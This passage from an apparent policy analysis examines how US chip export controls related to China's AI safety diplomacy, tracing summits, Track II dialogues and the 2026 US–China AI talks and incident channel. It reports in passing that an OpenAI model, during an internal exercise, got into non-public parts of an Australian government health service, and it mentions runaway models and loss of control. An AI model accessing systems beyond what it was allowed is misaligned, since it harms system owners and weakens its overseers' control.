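Xi also moved the objection, which in 2021 had come under international cooperation, next to help for developing countries. In 2026 he put it in his point on safety, right after saying that AI must always remain under human control and that countries need early warning and emergency response systems. China had made a similar change in 2025 in *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件* ("China's submission on the opportunities and challenges of military AI"), where it asked governments to reduce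 the risk of proliferation without hindering innovation and peaceful use. The matching point in 2021 did not include that condition. China seems worried that safety will become a new justification for export controls, and the US Treasury's 2024 argument about loss of control gave it grounds for that worry.

Meanwhile, the safety language around the objection had become more specific. Xi said countries should keep improving their measures to prevent "loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says this was his first known mention of that risk for AI in particular. She is not convinced that he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it, since Chinese leaders also use "control" for political control and cybersecurity. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group sees a "subtle but meaningful" change and connects it with Chinese models approaching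 the frontier, but leaves open whether any action will follow.

Xi's speech had less about containment and more about risk than the earlier statements. This is mild evidence against the idea that resentment over chips was crowding out China's interest in AI safety, though a head of state opening an international conference is unlikely to dwell on a grievance, whatever he thinks privately.

The general wording could also be used against China. Arcesati mentions press reports that Beijing may restrict access to some Chinese open-source models. Foreign governments that lost access could then use China's own words to complain about technology barriers and the overstretching of national security.

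The tone of China's objections has been a poor predictor of what it does next. Less than four weeks after Fu accused unnamed countries of strangling foreign companies, Xi agreed with Biden on human control of nuclear weapons. About ten weeks after the mildly worded UN resolution, China declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint on military AI. The wording is better evidence of which arguments Chinese officials expect to persuade each audience.

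None of the 14 statements is known to say that China would refuse to discuss AI risks until Washington relaxed the chip controls. Such a condition would be stronger evidence than an insult that China linked the two issues. Beijing made a link of this kind plain when it halted nuclear talks over arms sales to Taiwan. China could still withhold cooperation without announcing a condition, by sending junior officials or never fixing a date, and its speeches would not reveal that.

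## What the cases share and where they differ

Dates, delegations and texts show better than speeches whether China quietly withheld cooperation on AI because of the chip controls. Between October 2022 and the end of 2025, none of China's refusals came directly after a tightening of the controls. But the US and Chinese governments did almost no technical work together, so there was little cooperation for the controls to damage.

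### From each control round to China's next move

The table pairs each round of chip controls with China's next act of engagement or refusal on AI, and lists its other acts before the following round. Where an event is dated only by month, the table gives a range of days.

| Control round | China's next act | Days | Other acts before the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022, first chip rules | AI ethics paper, 16 November | 40 | |
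| January 2023, Macau added | Signs Hague statement on military AI, 16 February | 16–46 | Security Council speech, 18 July |
| 17 October 2023, new thresholds | 2023 Initiative, 18 October | 1 | Signs Bletchley Declaration, 1 November; agrees to talks at Woodside, 15 November; co-sponsors US-led UN resolution, 21 March 2024 |
| 4 April 2024, corrections | Geneva dialogue, 14 May | 40 | Declines Seoul ministerial statement, 22 May; own UN resolution, 1 July; agrees to second AI meeting, 28 August; declines Seoul blueprint, 10 September; capacity-building plan, 25 September; Lima statement, 16 November |
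| 2 December 2024, memory and tools | Security Council speech, 19 December | 17 | Votes for UN military AI resolution, 24 December |
| 13 and 15 January 2025, diffusion rule and foundry checks | Davos speech, 21 January | 8 and 6 | Signs Paris statement, 11 February |
| March 2025, 42 organisations listed | Shanghai action plan, 26 July | 117–147 | |
| 9 April 2025, H20 licence | The same | 108 | |
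| 13 May 2025, diffusion rule dropped, Huawei warning | The same | 74 | |
| Late May 2025, design software | The same | About 60 | |
| July 2025, design software freed (loosened) | The same | Up to 25 | |
| 14 July 2025, H20 licences promised (loosened) | The same | 12 | |
| 11 August 2025, H20 revenue deal (loosened) | Backs UN panel and dialogue, 26 August | 15 | |
| September 2025, 23 organisations listed | Security Council speech, 24 September | Up to 23 | |
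| 29 September 2025, Affiliates Rule | Xi promotes WAICO at APEC, 1 November | 33 | |
| 10 November 2025, Affiliates Rule suspended (loosened) | Declines Spanish text on military AI, February 2026 | 83–110 | |
| 8 December 2025, H200 sales announced (loosened) | The same | 55–82 | |

China signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, 15 days after BIS tightened its chip thresholds. Britain had chosen the summit's date and invited its guests before BIS acted, so the short interval mostly reflects two unrelated schedules rather than a quick and generous response to damaging rules.

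Unofficial talks work the same way. On 10 January 2025 Colin Kahl, a former US defence official, said that the next round of the US–China talks he was leading would be held in Munich in February, according to a Brookings transcript (2025). The diffusion rule came out three days later, so the 31 days between the rule and the Munich meeting do not measure how quickly anyone decided to keep talking.

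Short gaps would also be likely by chance. The table lists 22 Chinese acts between November 2022 and November 2025, or about one every seven weeks. Some Chinese initiative or vote would therefore have come soon after a control round on almost any date.

The intervals are more useful for showing when China could have cancelled but did not. After each of the 11 rounds that clearly tightened the controls, China's next act was a form of engagement. The two Seoul refusals came 218 and 329 days after the October 2023 rules. The only time China's next act after a round was a refusal was at the end of 2025, after two loosenings, which is the opposite of what retaliation would produce.

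The table exaggerates the long gap in the spring of 2025, which looks more like a withdrawal. No summit in the Bletchley series took place between February 2025 and the end of the year. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that China also began a formal AI dialogue with Britain in 2025, and counting it could shorten some of the intervals.

### The cases on five yardsticks

| Case | Attendance | Leading representative | Commitment | Continuity | Control of the venue |
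|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics paper, November 2022 | Yes | Ambassador | Own proposals | Later Chinese papers repeat them | Members of a UN convention |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Yes | Vice-minister | Shared principles | More summits and a scientific report | Britain |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Yes | Department head | Readouts only | No second meeting by the end of 2025 | Both governments |
| Seoul summits, May and September 2024 | Yes | Deputy department head in September | None | Signed in Paris, declined in Spain | South Korea and partners |
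| UN resolution, July 2024 | Yes | Ambassador | Shared principles | Workshops and a Group of Friends | China drafted, all members could vote |
| Lima, November 2024 | Yes | President | One shared principle | No formal follow-up | Both governments |
| Paris, February 2025 | Yes | Vice-premier | Shared principles | New safety association | France |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Host | Premier | Own proposals | WAICO treaty in 2026 | China |

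China kept attending government talks on AI as the US tightened chip controls, and it is not known to have turned down an invitation in these years. Many of its appearances were at the UN, where it has a seat, or at its own events, which makes this record less impressive. Of the summits it was invited to, only those in The Hague, Bletchley and Paris opened within about six weeks of a tightening.

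Before 2026, the rank of the officials representing China rose more clearly at events abroad than at events in China. China sent a vice-minister to Bletchley and a vice-premier to Paris. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that Ding Xuexiang, China's top science and technology official and one of its seven most senior leaders, called for cooperation on AI safety at Davos six days after the last Biden chip rules. At events in China, top leaders were already involved by 2023, when Xi himself launched the Initiative in Beijing. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes Premier Li Qiang's opening speech in Shanghai in 2025 as a continuation of high-level support for the conference.

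Commitments stayed general in every case. The most specific was Wang Yi's promise to hold ten workshops by the end of 2025, which were mainly training for developing countries. Even the Lima statement, on a narrower and more dangerous subject, did not define human control. China never reached joint work with a Western government, the top level of the commitment scale.

The bilateral talks between the US and Chinese governments had the least continuity. Ryan Hass, a former US official, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) and blamed poor diplomatic preparation, which left the two sides with different expectations. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more positive. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, he writes that Geneva made AI a "standing item" in official dialogue,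 which is hard to reconcile with there having been only one meeting. Concordia AI notes that another Chinese scholar, Zhao Hai, publicly called for the official talks to be revived in January 2026. China's new dialogue with Britain suggests that it was not avoiding bilateral talks on AI in general.

The Geneva talks had hardly become a technical channel, so it is also an overstatement to say that one lapsed. A month later, American and Chinese experts meeting in Bali concluded that the official talks needed more professional exchange "at the technical level", according to CISS (2024).

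China's shift towards the UN and Chinese-led bodies is real but easy to overstate. Mishra borrows the political scientist Robert Keohane's term "contested multilateralism" to describe states turning to a different institution or creating a rival one. China did both, by promoting UN talks and then proposing WAICO. But its preference for the UN was not new, since it had submitted its AI papers of 2021 and 2022 to a UN convention.

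The United States contributed to the shift by pulling back, which would have made China look more prominent at the UN even if China had changed nothing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a Security Council meeting in 2025 that Washington would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI.

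Three cases fit these patterns badly. China made its most sensitive statement at Lima, in a meeting between the US and Chinese leaders, and the text was one that Washington had wanted for a year. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution that contained much more about testing than China's own. That December it voted for a Dutch and South Korean text on military AI, three weeks after BIS had cut off China's supply of high-bandwidth memory. China would have had little reason to take any of these steps if it had been retreating into its own institutions.

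### Signatures against technical exchange

China's engagement dropped sharply in 2024 and recovered in 2025 if one counts only the texts it signed at invitation-only summits. It signed both texts in 2023, neither of the two in 2024 and the only one in 2025. Counting votes at the UN as well removes most of the drop, because in 2024 China backed three AI resolutions and abstained on one about autonomous weapons.

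The record is bleaker for sustained technical exchange. Singer suggests a modest version in which the US and Chinese governments would compare how they organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave, without sharing specialist biological knowledge or the prompts they use to extract sensitive data. There is no public record of even one such exchange from 2022 to 2025. The two governments held one official meeting on AI of any kind in 2024 and none in 2025.

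Both sides could do the safety work. Singer reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic found the results of Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks similar to his own company's.

Changes in China's behaviour are easier to detect from its signatures, because there were enough texts for the number it signed to rise or fall. Technical exchange is a better measure of how much cooperation there was, but it began at almost nothing, so it cannot show that chip controls reduced cooperation.

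### The unofficial talks

Scientists and former officials kept meeting throughout the period. The two best-documented series are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and the talks on AI and national security that Brookings runs with CISS, Tsinghua University's security centre.

| Date | Meeting | Place | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2022 | Brookings–Tsinghua 6 | Online | Common terms, confidence-building |
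| By August 2023 | Brookings–Tsinghua 7 | | Set up a group on terminology |
| 29 September 2023 | Brookings–Tsinghua 8 | Milan | Terms, military scenarios |
| October 2023 | IDAIS 1 | Ditchley Park | Risks of advanced AI |
| February 2024 | Brookings–Tsinghua 9 | Munich | Autonomy, weapons systems |
| 10–11 March 2024 | IDAIS 2 | Beijing | Red lines |
| 16–17 June 2024 | Brookings–Tsinghua 10 | Bali | Official talks, crisis simulation |
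| 5–8 September 2024 | IDAIS 3 | Venice | Emergency plans, verification |
| 7 October 2024 | Brookings–Tsinghua 11 | Venice | Catastrophic risks, disinformation |
| 13–14 February 2025 | Brookings–Tsinghua 12 | Munich | Risk levels, AI in military command |
| 22–25 July 2025 | IDAIS 4 | Shanghai | Deceptive AI, loss of control |
| 15–16 November 2025 | Brookings–Tsinghua 13 | Dubai | Loss of control, nuclear weapons |
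| 11–12 February 2026 | Brookings–Tsinghua 14 | Munich | Loss of control, biological risks |
| 17–19 April 2026 | IDAIS 5 | London | AI-enabled attacks |

Both series continued after every round of US chip controls from October 2023 onwards. The exact date of the first IDAIS meeting is unclear, so it may have taken place before or after the rules of 17 October. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* dates it to 31 October, but FAR.AI Staff's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) announced the results a day earlier. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society") lists all five meetings.

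The Brookings–Tsinghua series is the only case that can be compared before and after the first chip rules of October 2022, and its pace hardly changed. The organisers held six or seven rounds in the three years before the rules and five or six in the three years after. The counts are uncertain because the seventh round could have taken place before or after the rules. CISS (2022) records the sixth round in April 2022, and according to CISS there had been seven by August 2023.

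Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, say the teams held two rounds a year even at the worst point in relations. This slightly overstates the pace, since they held three rounds in 2022 and 2023 combined. The pace slowed again in 2025, when nine months passed between the rounds in Munich and Dubai. Washington restricted the H20 chip during that gap, but other unofficial contacts continued. CISS and the Carnegie Endowment met online that April, according to CISS (2025). A separate dialogue on the digital economy discussed both semiconductors and AI and published its recommendations in October (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations [NCUSCR], 2025).

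The agenda of the Brookings–Tsinghua talks also shifted toward extreme risks. In Milan, the experts discussed drone swarms and other military uses, according to CISS (2023). By November 2025, according to CISS's account of the Dubai round (2025), they were trying to agree on what "loss of control" means and building on the Lima statement. The Shanghai action plan, published four months earlier, does not mention loss of control.

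Progress was slow even here. Tsinghua's experts proposed 64 terms for a shared vocabulary and Brookings' experts proposed 42; 25 of the terms overlapped. In February 2024, more than four years into the project, the two teams were discussing the first six terms, according to CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). These were sustained exchanges about concepts and did not include joint tests of models. Xiao and Zhu say both institutes invited official observers and sent reports to their governments, but the governments were free to ignore them.

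The chip controls may have affected who signed the IDAIS statements. Staff of Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence signed both 2024 statements. BIS put the two organisations on the Entity List in early 2025, and nobody from either signed in Shanghai that July. The listings may have discouraged them or the organisers. But Zeng Yi, who had signed the first three statements, did not sign in Shanghai either, and a ByteDance researcher who signed in Beijing did not sign again, so the lists changed for other reasons as well.

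### Retaliation in trade

China's trade agencies could act fast. They banned mineral exports to the United States one day after the December 2024 rules and announced rare earth limits ten days after the Affiliates Rule. The World Trade Organization complaint took longer, coming 66 days after the first round of chip controls. Beijing's pressure on companies not to buy the H20 looks more like support for Chinese chipmakers than retaliation, because the regulator summoned Nvidia 17 days after Washington promised to allow sales of the chip to China again.

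China announced no comparable reprisal in AI diplomacy, although it had suspended other talks because of disputes over Taiwan. Xi was promoting WAICO about three weeks after the rare earth announcement. Bureaucratic delay is a poor explanation for this restraint, since Beijing could retaliate within days. If China did retaliate without announcing it, the reprisal most likely involved the second round of the Geneva dialogue, which China agreed to in August 2024 without setting a date.

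Nobody knows what China would have done without the chip controls. It might have signed in Seoul or met American officials a second time, or acted no differently. The effect of the controls is hard to isolate because they were in force throughout, alongside the boom in generative AI and a change of US president. The years before October 2022 are a poor baseline because governments had barely begun to hold talks on AI safety. The Brookings–Tsinghua series covers the periods before and after the controls began, but scholars' willingness to keep meeting is weak evidence of what their governments would have agreed to.

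## Three explanations of the record and the test of 2026

The US and Chinese governments resumed talks on AI in September 2026, more than two years after they met in Geneva. By then, specialists had explained China's behaviour under the chip controls in three main ways. Some think the controls prevent serious cooperation by destroying trust. Others think each government talks about AI when it fears accidents, largely regardless of chips. A third group thinks China joins talks because the United States is ahead, then uses them to seek relief from the controls that help maintain the US lead.

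### Controls and trust

Chinese officials treat cooperation on AI as part of their wider relationship with Washington. In September 2026 the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the AI dialogue integral to a relationship of "strategic stability" based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Guo did not mention chips, but Beijing has complained about the chip controls since 2022, so by this logic the controls weaken the basis for any talks. In line with this reasoning, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University advised against new technology restrictions just before a dialogue.

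The technology policy specialist Paul Triolo makes an American version of the argument. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a policy memo supporting tighter chip controls. Triolo replied that the memo did not explain how deeper safety talks could survive the diplomatic consequences. According to the news site Domino Theory, he wrote that publicly attributing China's progress to loopholes and illicit copying "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier".

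The argument is strongest for technical work. To compare tests for dangerous abilities, each government has to tell the other something about how its models fail. Chinese officials have reason to suspect that Washington would use what it learned to design the next restriction, since the US Treasury had already cited loss of control to justify limits on investment in Chinese AI. This distrust would help explain why the two governments did no technical work together between 2022 and 2025.

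Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Washington should be willing to loosen the controls in exchange for an AI safety pact because the controls failed to stop China from building powerful AI. He also calls them "an act of aggression".

The main difficulty for the trust argument is that China endorsed international texts on AI within weeks of new controls, both at Bletchley and at the UN. Mallaby's exchange might also gain very little, because it offers American AI chips, which Beijing has discouraged companies from buying. China would probably prefer chipmaking tools, which Washington could not easily take back if the pact failed.

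### Self-interest without trust

The two governments may not need to trust each other. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer for its own security, whatever the other does. Sheehan expects the most important decisions to come from within each country and treats a binding agreement as a bonus.

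Talks would still be useful because officials could share warnings and testing methods, and judge how well the other side understands a danger. Sheehan does not think Americans should simply believe a Chinese official who claims to take a risk "very seriously", but a detailed conversation often reveals whether the official's government has thought about it. Without such conversations, he argues, each country's leaders will assume that the other country is neglecting safety to win the race.

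Learning to test for a dangerous ability can also help a developer build it. Sheehan would weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability. He thinks a technique that made models 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would probably be worth giving to an adversary. Supporters of the chip controls could reply that nobody can estimate either number reliably in advance.

Singer, also at Carnegie, argues that by May 2026 the US and China could have a conversation that was impossible in 2024. New American models, including Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, had found software security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks. Singer expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon, which would give both governments the same problem. He wants them to discuss baseline tests for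 AI systems, like crash tests for cars, with AI companies advising US officials on what they can safely share.

The unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua support this view, since they continued after every round of controls. But Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks trust matters as well as self-interest. He told reporters that the governments might start by exchanging non-sensitive technical information, and warned that distrust could slow them down, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

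Self-interest does not easily explain the long gap after Geneva. Both countries would have benefited from avoiding AI accidents in 2024 and 2025, yet their governments did not meet again. Singer answers that only the American side took the most extreme risks seriously at first. He may be right, but this makes the explanation hard to disprove, because any missed meeting can be put down to interest that was not yet strong enough.

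Chips have also come up in the talks more than self-interest alone would explain. Sheehan says the dialogue must not become a way for China to offer more safety in return for looser controls, and that Washington should "walk away" if this is all Beijing wants. He would probably not need to warn against this if the two subjects stayed separate on their own.

### The US lead as leverage

Bessent told CNBC in May 2026 that the two countries would not be "having the same discussions" if China were as far ahead as the United States was. Domino Theory points out that he did not say how much of the American lead depended on export controls. Anthropic makes the connection directly in its memo, arguing that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush their releases and spend less time on safety, and both governments would hesitate to regulate "for fear of falling behind". Anthropic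 competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the controls it recommends.

Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, makes the most developed version of the argument. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he accepts that both countries want to stop terrorists from using AI to build biological weapons. But he thinks Beijing worries more about falling further behind, and sees safety talks as a way to get technology. His main evidence is the Geneva talks, where Chinese delegates complained about chip controls.

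McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's calculation. Washington could loosen the controls and hope China kept its promises, wait for a frightening accident, or apply "maximum pressure" by closing loopholes in the controls. He prefers pressure. He estimated that China was eight months behind in AI and that much tighter controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. In his view, Chinese leaders would then fear American AI enough to want limits on both sides, and would keep their promises for fear of being caught. He would hold safety talks in the meantime but keep export controls off the agenda.

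McGuire's own account of Chinese thinking gives a reason to doubt this. He writes that leading Chinese military strategists believe the Soviet Union weakened itself by making concessions in arms control. Leaders who accept that lesson might refuse to negotiate from weakness, however far behind they were. McGuire also notes that American and Soviet negotiators made no progress until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests nine months later. That history is better evidence that a shared scare leads to agreement than that pressure does.

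The events of 2022 to 2025 do not help McGuire much either, since China and the United States made only one joint statement on AI risk in those years, the nuclear pledge at Lima. He considers the pledge a special case because he thinks neither country would give up the advantages of AI in any other military field. The pledge still shows that China could agree to something without relief from the controls.

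A lead in AI does not necessarily make a country more careful, though Anthropic's argument requires that it does. In September 2026 Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

| Explanation | If Washington tightens controls | If Washington loosens them | What China would want from talks |
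|---|---|---|---|
| Controls destroy trust | China delays talks or shares less | China becomes more cooperative | Fairer treatment, then cooperation |
| Both governments fear accidents | Little change | Little change | Warnings and testing methods |
| The US lead gives leverage | China eventually accepts limits | China has less reason to accept limits | Relief from the controls |

### The agreement to talk, May 2026

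Washington loosened and tightened the controls in 2026, and the two governments revived their AI talks in the same year.

| 2026 | Chips and trade | AI diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | BIS begins considering H200 sales case by case | |
| May | | Governments agree to a dialogue around the Beijing summit |
| 20 September | Trade talks in New York | First AI session, within the trade talks |
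| 23–25 September | The two sides extend their trade truce by two months | Presidents agree on an incident channel in Washington |
| Early November | BIS extends the suspension of the Affiliates Rule | |
| 19 November | US rule on remote use of chips takes effect | Trump and Xi discuss AI risks in Shenzhen |

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May, and China confirmed the following week that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Bessent said it would cover best practices for keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors". Guo said only that it would help AI serve human progress and the common welfare. As in 2023, the American side described a narrower and more worrying subject than the Chinese side.

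The order of events fits the trust argument, since the dialogue came four months after Washington decided to allow H200 sales. But that decision had produced no sales by late February, and Washington was still blocking sales of more advanced chips such as the B30A. The trade truce of the previous autumn probably did more for relations than the H200 decision.

Bessent's concern about non-state actors is better evidence for self-interest, because it came soon after the new models' cybersecurity capabilities became clear. McGuire's argument is neither much stronger nor much weaker. He thought China had long wanted a dialogue and predicted that it would refuse meaningful limits on its own AI, and the May agreement contained no such limits.

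### An AI session inside the trade talks

The first session took place in New York on 20 September. He Lifeng, the vice-premier who leads China's trade negotiations, met Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the economic talks in some detail but has only one sentence about AI. The officials discussed setting up a channel for AI concerns, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026).

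Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). This was a big change from Geneva, where a diplomat had led the Chinese delegation. A vice-premier now represented China, but his job was trade, and neither Chinese account mentions anyone with technical knowledge of AI.

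The arrangement gives some support to McGuire's suspicion that Beijing wants to bargain over controls, because the same people were now discussing both AI and trade restrictions. It is also close to what Sheehan had warned against in July. But Washington accepted the arrangement too, and Bessent led both parts of the talks for the American side. Neither Chinese account mentions chips, but the Chinese side could have raised them in the trade discussion on the same day.

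### The channel for AI incidents

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments announced a permanent AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. The main difference is that the Americans promised another exchange "by November" and the Chinese promised one "in November".

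They also used different names. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI. According to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese text still used "AI", as did Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

The channel is meant to let one government quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving its models. Without a warning, a government whose computers were attacked by the other country's runaway model might conclude that the other country had ordered the attack. But EconoTimes reports that neither side has explained who will staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what should happen after an alert.

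EconoTimes also reports that during an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records. If an American model got into a Chinese ministry's systems in the same way, nothing published so far would settle whether Washington had to report it.

Some people on the Chinese side seem to want stricter rules. People involved in the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been short in September and that the governments planned to take up specific issues in November. In 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in their November AI dialogue"), the account suggests agreeing on what counts as a major risk, setting deadlines for reporting incidents, and deciding what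 happens if a country fails to report one. It also proposes giving more countries a say in AI governance, a familiar Chinese theme. The article does not mention chips, but Beijing would be unlikely to reveal a bargaining demand in a public commentary.

The incident channel is the best evidence from 2026 for the self-interest explanation. It requires neither country to give up technology or slow its progress, and both would gain from avoiding a misunderstanding. No disaster comparable to the Cuban Missile Crisis preceded it, which counts slightly against McGuire's view that China will cooperate only after heavy pressure or a shock. He could fairly answer that a telephone line does not limit what China may build.

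Chips were also an issue at the Washington summit. The extension of the trade truce appeared to defer the dispute over technology restrictions to the next round of negotiations, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that the governments would keep discussing both AI and technology-transfer licences. There is no public evidence that either side traded one for the other.

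### The November chip rule and the Shenzhen meeting

The US rule on chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies took effect on 19 November. Remote access was one of the loopholes McGuire wanted to close. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting amid "fresh friction" over chips.

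Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Trump included "super intelligence" among the areas where he wanted more cooperation. The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention chips. Xi did ask both sides to "address each other's concerns" on trade, which could include chips.

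The presidents may have agreed on more than this. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on basic safety measures for AI, but BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and the Chinese readout includes nothing so specific.

Shenzhen resembles Bletchley in that China went ahead with an AI discussion just as Washington tightened the controls. It is weak evidence against the trust argument for a similar reason, since the date had been set long before and China was the host. Xi had gone to the airport to welcome Trump, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. A public quarrel about chips would have spoiled his summit. Any damage to trust would be more likely to appear later, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test the improvement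 in relations.

### The round due in November

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November as planned. In September Bessent said senior officials would discuss AI risks again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) ("US treasury secretary: US and China will continue discussing AI in Shenzhen"). On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also linked the new dialogue to Shenzhen.

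But the governments had announced no separate date for the exchange by 17 November, the day before the Shenzhen summit opened. A week later, a photo caption in Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US and China discuss next in their AI dialogue?") still described the next round as due that month. Officials may have met quietly during the summit, met in the last days of November, or not met that month. If they did meet, it is also unclear who attended and whether they discussed chips.

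The round would have been the best test of the year. It was the first official AI session due around the time of a major tightening since the dialogue had resumed, and a lack of trust should matter when the subject is testing methods. Even a missed date would be hard to interpret. When the rule took effect, the governments had not yet set a day, so slow preparation or a crowded summit could have caused the delay.

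### Why 2026 leaves the question open

Washington both loosened and tightened the controls during the year. The dialogue began after the H200 decision and continued as far as Shenzhen despite the remote access rule, so supporters of each explanation can point to a sequence of events that fits it. The trade truce and three presidential meetings also improved relations in ways that had little to do with chips.

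The new cyber capabilities are an even bigger complication because they gave both governments a stronger reason to talk in the same months that Washington was adjusting the controls. If the dialogue had begun in a year without such models, the January loosening would be a more convincing cause. China's willingness to talk would be better evidence that it acts from self-interest if the models had appeared in a year when the controls were steadily tightening.

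The explanations also overlap. In May, Bessent credited the American lead for the talks, and in November he described them as a way to manage shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". China could likewise want both fewer accidents and more chips, and pursue them through the same negotiators.

Certain events would better distinguish the three explanations. If China refused to meet and cited the remote access rule, that would support Triolo. If regular exchanges on testing continued as chip controls tightened further, that would support Sheehan. McGuire's case would be much stronger if China accepted limits on its own models as the American lead grew. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and the trade truce and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule expire on 10 January 2027.
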